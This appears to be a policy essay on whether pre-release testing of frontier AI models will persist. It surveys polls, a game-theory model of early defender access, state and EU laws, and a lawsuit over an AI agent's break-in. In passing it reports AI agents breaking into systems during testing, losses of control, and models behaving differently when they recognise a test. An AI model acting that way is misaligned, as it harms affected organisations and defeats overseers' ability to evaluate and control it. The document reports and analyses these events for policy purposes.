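Chapman University happened to begin its annual survey of American fears on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek article on the results, reports that 52% feared AI's effect on politics and 50% its effect on the economy. Both were among the ten most common fears. Chapman had not asked about AI in this way before, so the results cannot show whether Mythos made people more afraid.

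Few people name AI when asked, without a list to choose from, what the country's most important problem is. In Gallup's monthly *Most Important Problem* table, the category for advances in computers and technology never rose above 1% between March and September 2026. In September, 31% named an economic problem and 30% named the government or poor leadership. Gallup may count some worries about AI under jobs or the economy, and a change of half a percentage point in such a poll means little. But the table shows no jump after Mythos or after the July break-ins.

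The November elections suggest the same. When CBS News (2026) asked voters which issue mattered most to them, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. AI data centres did affect many voters' choices, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed having one in their own community. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and they were also the ones who opposed the data centres. So the vote partly expressed a view about AI, but candidates could satisfy that view by blocking data centres. Opposition to data centres also began before Mythos. Butler notes that national polls by Marquette University's law school had found strong doubts about their costs since January.

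The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who wants a slower race between developers, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the vote against the governing party. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. That fits the idea that new shocks renew political will, but Wiblin also guesses that overcoming a presidential veto would take another event at least as shocking. He expects that the legislators involved by then would know less about AI than those working on it now, and that better-informed groups would rally behind a simple demand to ban superintelligence.

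The argument from repeated shocks therefore holds for concern about AI, at least over eight months, but much less well for the rule that a developer must test a model before release. During 2026 attention moved from criminals who might use a model to agents that misbehaved on their own, and voters were also thinking about electricity and jobs. Each alarm led to a different remedy, such as software repair, incident reports or auditors, and the next may lead to a ban. The argument also depends on a steady supply of frightening events, some of which better tests would have prevented.

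### A game about early access

Speed also affects what happens between the tests and the general release. Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and wait, often 90 days, before publishing. This practice, called responsible disclosure, has become an industry norm even though people find flaws all the time. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that AI is now undermining it. Attackers with a capable model can find the same flaw themselves, and they can turn a published fix into a working attack within hours, which used to take days or weeks.

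Landolt and colleagues propose delaying a model's general release instead of the disclosure of a flaw. In their three-player game, an AI developer moves first and chooses how long defenders have the new model while attackers have only the previous one. The developer can also release the model to everyone at once or to nobody.

The defender and the attacker then race over a small number of flaws. Each week, each side attempts one step, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or wait for the defender's repair and work backwards from that. It can then attack every week, but does less damage as more users install the repair.

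The average wait for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of success. At the chances the paper assigns to Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about three weeks to find a particular flaw and four to write the exploit, or about seven in total. A defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to ship a repair, because the defender has more steps to complete. An attacker who has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly 12 weeks, so a defender with Mythos Preview finishes first. These averages are for a single flaw and leave out the attacker's other route, which is to work from the published repair.

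Better models therefore don't help the defender in this game if both sides get them together. When both move from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender's losses hardly change. The defender gains when it alone has the better model. The developer loses a fixed amount for each week it delays general release, so it extends the defender's early access only until another week would lose more than it protects. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws in play, the best delay is 24 weeks. It lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 with immediate release to everyone. Project Glasswing was a real attempt at something similar. Mozilla reportedly used its early access to find and repair 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

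The 168-day window depends heavily on how Landolt and colleagues calibrated the game. With one flaw instead of two, it falls to about 12 weeks. Real software contains far more than two flaws. They could not observe what a week of delay costs a developer, so they chose a value from the range in which neither immediate release nor a complete embargo is best. A higher cost makes the window shorter. They used published industry data for the speed at which users install repairs.

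OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimated each model's weekly chance of success from benchmark results by playing a panel of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates by as much as the panel disagreed, some early access was still the best choice in 95% of their runs for the step to Mythos Preview. But five roles played by the same model may make the same mistakes, so their disagreement probably understates the uncertainty. Landolt and colleagues claim to identify a good strategy, not a precise duration. Their results support giving defenders a head start of months, but are weak evidence for 168 days specifically.

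The game also covers only one developer and one release, and leaves repeated releases and competition to future work. A 168-day window would outlast three typical leads on Epoch AI's index. It would also outlast the four months that open-weight models take to catch up on average, after which attackers may not need the restricted model. Mythos Preview may have had a longer lead in cyberattacks, since Epoch AI earlier estimated that it was seven months ahead of the trend. Still, rivals' releases give a developer more to lose from each week of delay, and a developer reasoning as in the game would shorten the window. Defenders could then get less time each year even if developers still accepted the idea of a head start.

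Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with its extra safeguards, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Such safeguards, which the game leaves out, might let a company release a model sooner without helping attackers as much. The 30-day government review doesn't provide the head start, because it ends when trusted partners first receive the model.

### Where the comparison with disasters breaks down

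AI developers decide when to release the next model and also run most of the tests, so fading care can itself speed up the hazard, whereas a hurricane doesn't come sooner because people drop their insurance. Industrial accidents are a closer comparison, since drug companies and reactor owners also create the dangers they are supposed to control. But there are few AI developers, which might make agreement easier. Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months and never by less than four. A norm among a few American companies can therefore cover the most capable models for now, but not the models of similar ability that appear elsewhere some months later.

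People can also correct lapses in disaster protection. A homeowner who let a policy lapse can buy another the next year, and Florida could restore a weakened building code, although the houses built in between would remain weak. Similarly, a developer that runs a closed model on its own computers can add filters or withdraw it, and in June the American government stopped access to Mythos and then restored it. Neither remedy works once a model's weights are public. A testing norm that holds for 19 releases out of 20 may therefore be good enough for closed models but fail badly for open-weight ones if the untested model is dangerous.

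The hazards of AI also change much faster than those of storms or drugs. A roof that can withstand a severe hurricane today will probably withstand one in ten years, and a well-run drug trial from 1990 is still informative because human bodies have hardly changed. Landolt and colleagues estimate that the chance of a model writing a working exploit in a given week rose from 4% with GPT-4o to 26% with Mythos Preview, less than two years later. These estimates, which also produced the 168 days, are uncertain, but AISI's simulated attacks show a change in the same direction. A test that finds a model harmless in January is weak evidence about the model that replaces it in March. Some dangers can also shrink, since attackers can't use a flaw that Mozilla has repaired against an updated browser. If a company ran the same tests for ten years, its rule would look durable, but the tests would probably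 have missed the main danger for most of that time.

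## What would keep testing in place once attention has gone?

A testing rule for AI has to last after people stop paying attention to it, but it also has to change as the models do, and a rule that is easy to update is usually easy to weaken. By the end of 2026, people had tried or proposed at least six ways of supporting such a rule, which differ most in who can remove them.

| Support | Who can end it | How | Example |
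|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The company's leaders | Publish a new version | Anthropic's pledge to pause |
| Executive order | The president or governor, or the next one | Sign another order | Biden's order of 2023 |
| Statute | The legislature, or Congress in the case of a state law | Vote to repeal or override it | California's SB 53 |
| Funded public body | Whoever sets its budget and chooses its head | Cut the money or leave the post empty | CAISSI |
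| Independent evaluator with guaranteed access | Whoever gave the guarantee | Let a contract run out, or change the law behind it | OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 |
| Conditions set by buyers or insurers | Each buyer or insurer | Leave the clause out of the next contract | The reactor owners' insurer, which requires membership of INPO |

Repealing a law or an order is a public act, so campaigners find out and can object. The other supports for testing can weaken without an announcement. A law can too, in a way, if nobody enforces it.

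How secure an evaluator's access is depends on what guarantees it. OpenAI's November agreements are only pilots. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order asking for expert advice by 16 November on placing state-approved auditors inside frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). A state law could make such access hard to withdraw, but so far there is only the order, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

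Buyers can put a different kind of pressure on developers. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes that the federal government require independent biological tests of any model it buys or deploys. SecureBio does such tests, so it would benefit, but the idea is sound within limits because a developer that refused would lose a large customer. However, an agency in a hurry for the newest model might waive the requirement. Insurers have less power over AI developers than over reactor owners, who cannot operate without cover. An insurer could charge a careless AI developer more but could not stop a release.

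### What the laws require

Of the laws passed by December 2026, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring tests before release. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks, and report serious incidents. The article requiring evaluation doesn't specify when it must happen. The preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, refers to evaluation before a model first goes on the market and allows either internal or outside testers.

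The EU's code of practice fills some of the gaps. Companies that sign it agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model before release. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign, and developers that don't sign have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

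Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model using its own staff or outside experts, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $20 billion could pay up to $600 million. But the Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so a developer can release a model first and dispute any objections afterwards. Repealing the Act would be hard because it would take a Commission proposal, a vote in the European Parliament and the support of most member governments. A Commission that wanted to avoid conflict could more easily open few cases.

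The American state laws mostly enforce whatever a developer has already promised. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer with a frontier model and revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, and reviews the results before releasing a model. SB 53 doesn't prescribe any tests or thresholds, so a company whose framework describes very little testing could comply while doing very little.

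Some of SB 53's other requirements would have changed what developers did in 2025. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement by the time it releases a model. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks late, which would now be a violation if the model was above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind gave any reasons when they loosened theirs. The published reasons may be thin, but Barkett and colleagues' test for telling learning from drift needs them.

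Tarnwick, the imaginary developer that called nine of its twelve releases "updates", would still have some discretion over which releases count as new models. SB 53 covers "substantially modified" models but leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides which ones those are. Tarnwick would at least have to write down its definition, which critics could then quote.

The penalties are modest. A violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company classed as large, and only the attorney general can sue. The duty to report incidents is also limited. It applies to critical safety incidents, which generally involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. One clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but it excludes behaviour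 that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly have argued that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify. Newsom's September order also asked for advice on extending the duty to cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model, and large developers to follow their own frameworks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. The office could therefore adjust some details without going back to the legislature, which is useful because the technology changes fast, though a head more sympathetic to developers could also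 use that power to relax them. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, eleven days before the Mythos announcement, and SB 53 is older, so neither law can be a reaction to Mythos.

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a first for an American state. The legislature finished work on the bill, SB 315, by 29 May, seven weeks after the announcement (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in early July. The law otherwise has the same basic duties as the other two. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California has the same 24-hour limit for urgent cases but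 allows 15 days for the rest. While the Illinois bill was awaiting signature, the law firm Akerman argued that California and New York had no clear mechanism for checking whether developers follow their own frameworks. Auditors in Illinois will check this from 2028, but they won't judge whether the frameworks are any good, and a developer may release several models between audits.

California has not caught up with Illinois, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests it has. Under the main law, no developer has to undergo an audit as a condition of releasing a model (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a system for approving auditors, called independent verification organisations, and its sponsor's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill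 to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The law gives the state until January 2028 to write the procedures. Newsom's order brought the deadline forward to May 2027, but his successor could let it slip back.

Australia's government proposed stronger requirements on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website in June. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Frontier companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, and a new regulator would enforce this with "significant penalties". But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law, no starting date and no definition of the companies covered. The announcement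 also doesn't specify whether evaluators would see a model before its release.

| Law | Tests before release | Published safety policy | Outside audit | Incident reports | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation required, timing only in the preamble | Not in the Act itself | Optional, but expected under the code | Yes | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Only what the developer promises | Yes | No | Yes | January 2026 |
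| New York RAISE Act | Only what the developer promises | Yes | No | Yes | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only what the developer promises | Yes | Yearly, from 2028 | Yes | January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | No | No | Voluntary | No | January 2027 |
| Australian proposal | Independent evaluation, timing unstated | Yes | Independent evaluation | Yes | Not yet drafted |

### Suing over a test

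On 16 November, without waiting for any of these laws to mature, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He sued under the state's unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, neither of which was written with AI in mind. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

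The fines would probably be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control once, that would be $200,000 per defendant, though courts can count violations in other ways. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the conduct and change its practices. An order to change its practices would matter more than the fines because it would bind the company until a court lifted it, even if the public had lost interest in Hugging Face.

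The suit is about harm done during testing, so it gives developers a reason to test in secure conditions but does not require them to test. It may also make them less candid. The figure of 80 comes from what OpenAI told the attorney general's office, and another company might now count its incidents less carefully. Australia has considered "limited use protections", which would restrict how officials could use information a company volunteers in later enforcement against it. Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement left them out, although the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore them. But a regulator that promises not to use such reports can bring fewer cases like Bonta's.

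### What the next Congress could add

A federal statute would be the firmest way to keep testing in place in the United States, but Congress probably lacks the votes to pass one over a veto. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which he thinks is probably possible for an AI bill. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

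He suggests ways round the veto. Congress could put proper funding for CAISSI into a bill the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could question nominees for AI posts. Committees could make company staff answer under oath whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. Outsiders would learn more about how thorough the tests are from those answers than from most of the new laws, but hearings continue only while a committee chair is interested, and Congress has to vote on funding again every year.

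Congress could also weaken support for testing by preempting SB 53 and replacing the state duties with a weaker national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, so there was little appetite for removing those laws without replacing them. A deal that traded them for a modest federal rule might have a better chance of passing, and Congress could include it in the same unvetoable bill as CAISI's funding.

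### Who would fight for the rule?

Even laws that are hard to repeal need people to defend them. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He argued that reforms in the general interest are fragile because the public barely notices the benefits, while the groups that lost out stay organised and wait for a chance to win back what they had. A reform lasts when it changes this balance. Companies invest on the assumption that the new rules will stay, new businesses grow up around those rules, and the old opponents lose the agency that used to serve them.

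Airline deregulation in 1978 did all of this. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, new carriers entered, and Congress closed the board that had controlled fares, so companies that wanted the old protection back had no agency to ask for it. The 1996 farm reform didn't last. Congress passed a law meant to loosen the link between subsidies and crop prices, but when prices fell two years later it voted emergency payments, and in 2002 it restored much of the old system. The farm lobby and the agriculture committees were still there, and few people had invested anything in the reform.

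Patashnik also counted the market in sulphur dioxide permits as a reform that had taken hold. Congress created it in 1990 to reduce acid rain, and power companies had bought and saved valuable permits. Within a few years of the book's publication, court rulings and new regulations had made the permits almost worthless. Permit holders had good reason to defend the market, but the changes came through courts and an agency, where their lobbying had less influence.

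The most promising defenders of AI testing are AI auditors, a profession that doesn't quite exist yet. People whose business depends on a rule tend to oppose its repeal. Under AB 1405, which Newsom signed alongside SB 813, only registered auditors may audit compliance with California's AI laws from 2029, and Illinois will create steady work for them from 2028. Mondaq is already advising auditors to start preparing and investors to ask whether a company has had an audit. Law firms send out such advice because they expect clients to pay for more of it.

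Developers might also help keep testing in place. A company that has hired testers, built filters and put weeks of testing into its schedule has an interest in making its rivals do the same. The chemical industry had the same interest, but it could not save its security standards once they had an expiry date. Banks and software companies that get early access to restricted models would also lose something if the practice ended. State offices with staff and rule-making powers would probably defend their own work, as agencies usually do.

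Most of these groups would be defending audits, though, and an annual check on whether a company followed its own policy is very different from spending three weeks testing an unreleased model. If the auditing business grows and the testing business doesn't, the rule could become very secure without being very useful. The outside testers who do the harder work are mostly small organisations that depend on developers for access, so they are badly placed to campaign against a developer that cuts their time from three weeks to four days. Patashnik's theory would suggest giving these testers guaranteed work, for example by requiring audits to include tests of the models.

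### Should today's tests last?

All of this assumes that the tests are worth keeping, and much of the evidence about them suggests caution. Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's own tests, and models seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. Biological ability is even harder to measure. SecureBio combines several benchmarks into an index of it, but some newer models score below older ones because their safeguards refuse the questions, so the score mixes what a model can do with what its safeguards allow. A reader of SecureBio's essay reasonably asked how anyone would prove that a model with a higher score makes a novice more dangerous in a real laboratory. Trials with novices could help answer this, but they are slow and expensive.

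The usual answer is to require regular reviews by law. California's Department of Technology must reconsider the definitions in SB 53 every year from January 2027, and SB 813 requires the state to revise its criteria for auditors regularly. This is better than writing a particular benchmark into law. But the department can only recommend changes, so the 10^26 threshold will stay until the legislature acts, and legislatures act most readily after a shock. A yearly review is also slow for a field in which the leading model changes about every seven weeks. Regular reviews also give people who want looser rules a recurring chance to ask for them, as the Florida Senate bills of 2017 showed. Even so, they are much safer than an expiry date.

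A separate complaint is that the White House's framework is secret. Organisations asking for its release argue, as Stan reports, that keeping it private entrenches the biggest companies. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get models early, based on the functions they perform. A hospital or a regional bank could then tell whether it qualified. This wouldn't help a small developer, because the threshold that makes a model subject to review would still be classified. The government could describe that threshold in general terms without revealing the test questions. Even then, a review would be a greater burden for a company with 20 employees than for one with several thousand.

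The main argument against licensing is that it would delay releases. A compulsory 30-day review would take up more than half of a typical lead over competitors, and a licensing office without enough qualified staff could take much longer. Independent assessors are meant to check models without that wait. Under SB 813, a developer can hire an approved organisation at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, and a court may count the audit in the developer's favour in a later lawsuit. SecureBio would go further and offer liability protection to developers who submit their models and fix what the testers find.

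I doubt that either offer would attract the developers who most need checking, since they can decline. An assessor that wants to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient, even with a fixed fee. Credit rating agencies had much the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. While the science is immature, liability protection could also shield a company whose tests missed the danger. The government-sponsored research centres that Liu prefers would not need the developers' money, but the Pentagon would designate them, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the officials running the review.

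The hardest case is open-weight models. The state laws reserve their main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies can also build dangerous models, and the California Legislature accepted in SB 53's findings that those models might one day need a law of their own. Testing also restricts open-weight developers more than closed ones. A company that runs a closed model can fail a test of dangerous ability, add filters and release the model anyway. Users can strip the filters from an open-weight model, so a developer that fails the same test may have to hold it back. A strict rule could leave the most capable models to a few large American companies, and developers abroad might ignore it.

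Public testing capacity would help keep testing in place. A well-staffed government laboratory could test open-weight models for free and use results from closed models to warn defenders about what anyone might be able to download four months later. SecureBio wants this capacity built before a model crosses a dangerous line in biology, citing the events of June. By its account, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable, and the company responded by withdrawing the model worldwide. Officials with a trusted laboratory and an agreed procedure might have asked for something narrower.

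A laboratory can't make an open-weight model safe, though, and free tests only save the model's developer money. The laboratory also needs funding in years when nothing has gone wrong. CAISI has $10 million a year and no permanent director, and this was true even during the most alarming year for AI so far. If the next Congress does increase the budget, the following year's vote will be the first real test of whether the increase lasts, especially if little has happened in between.
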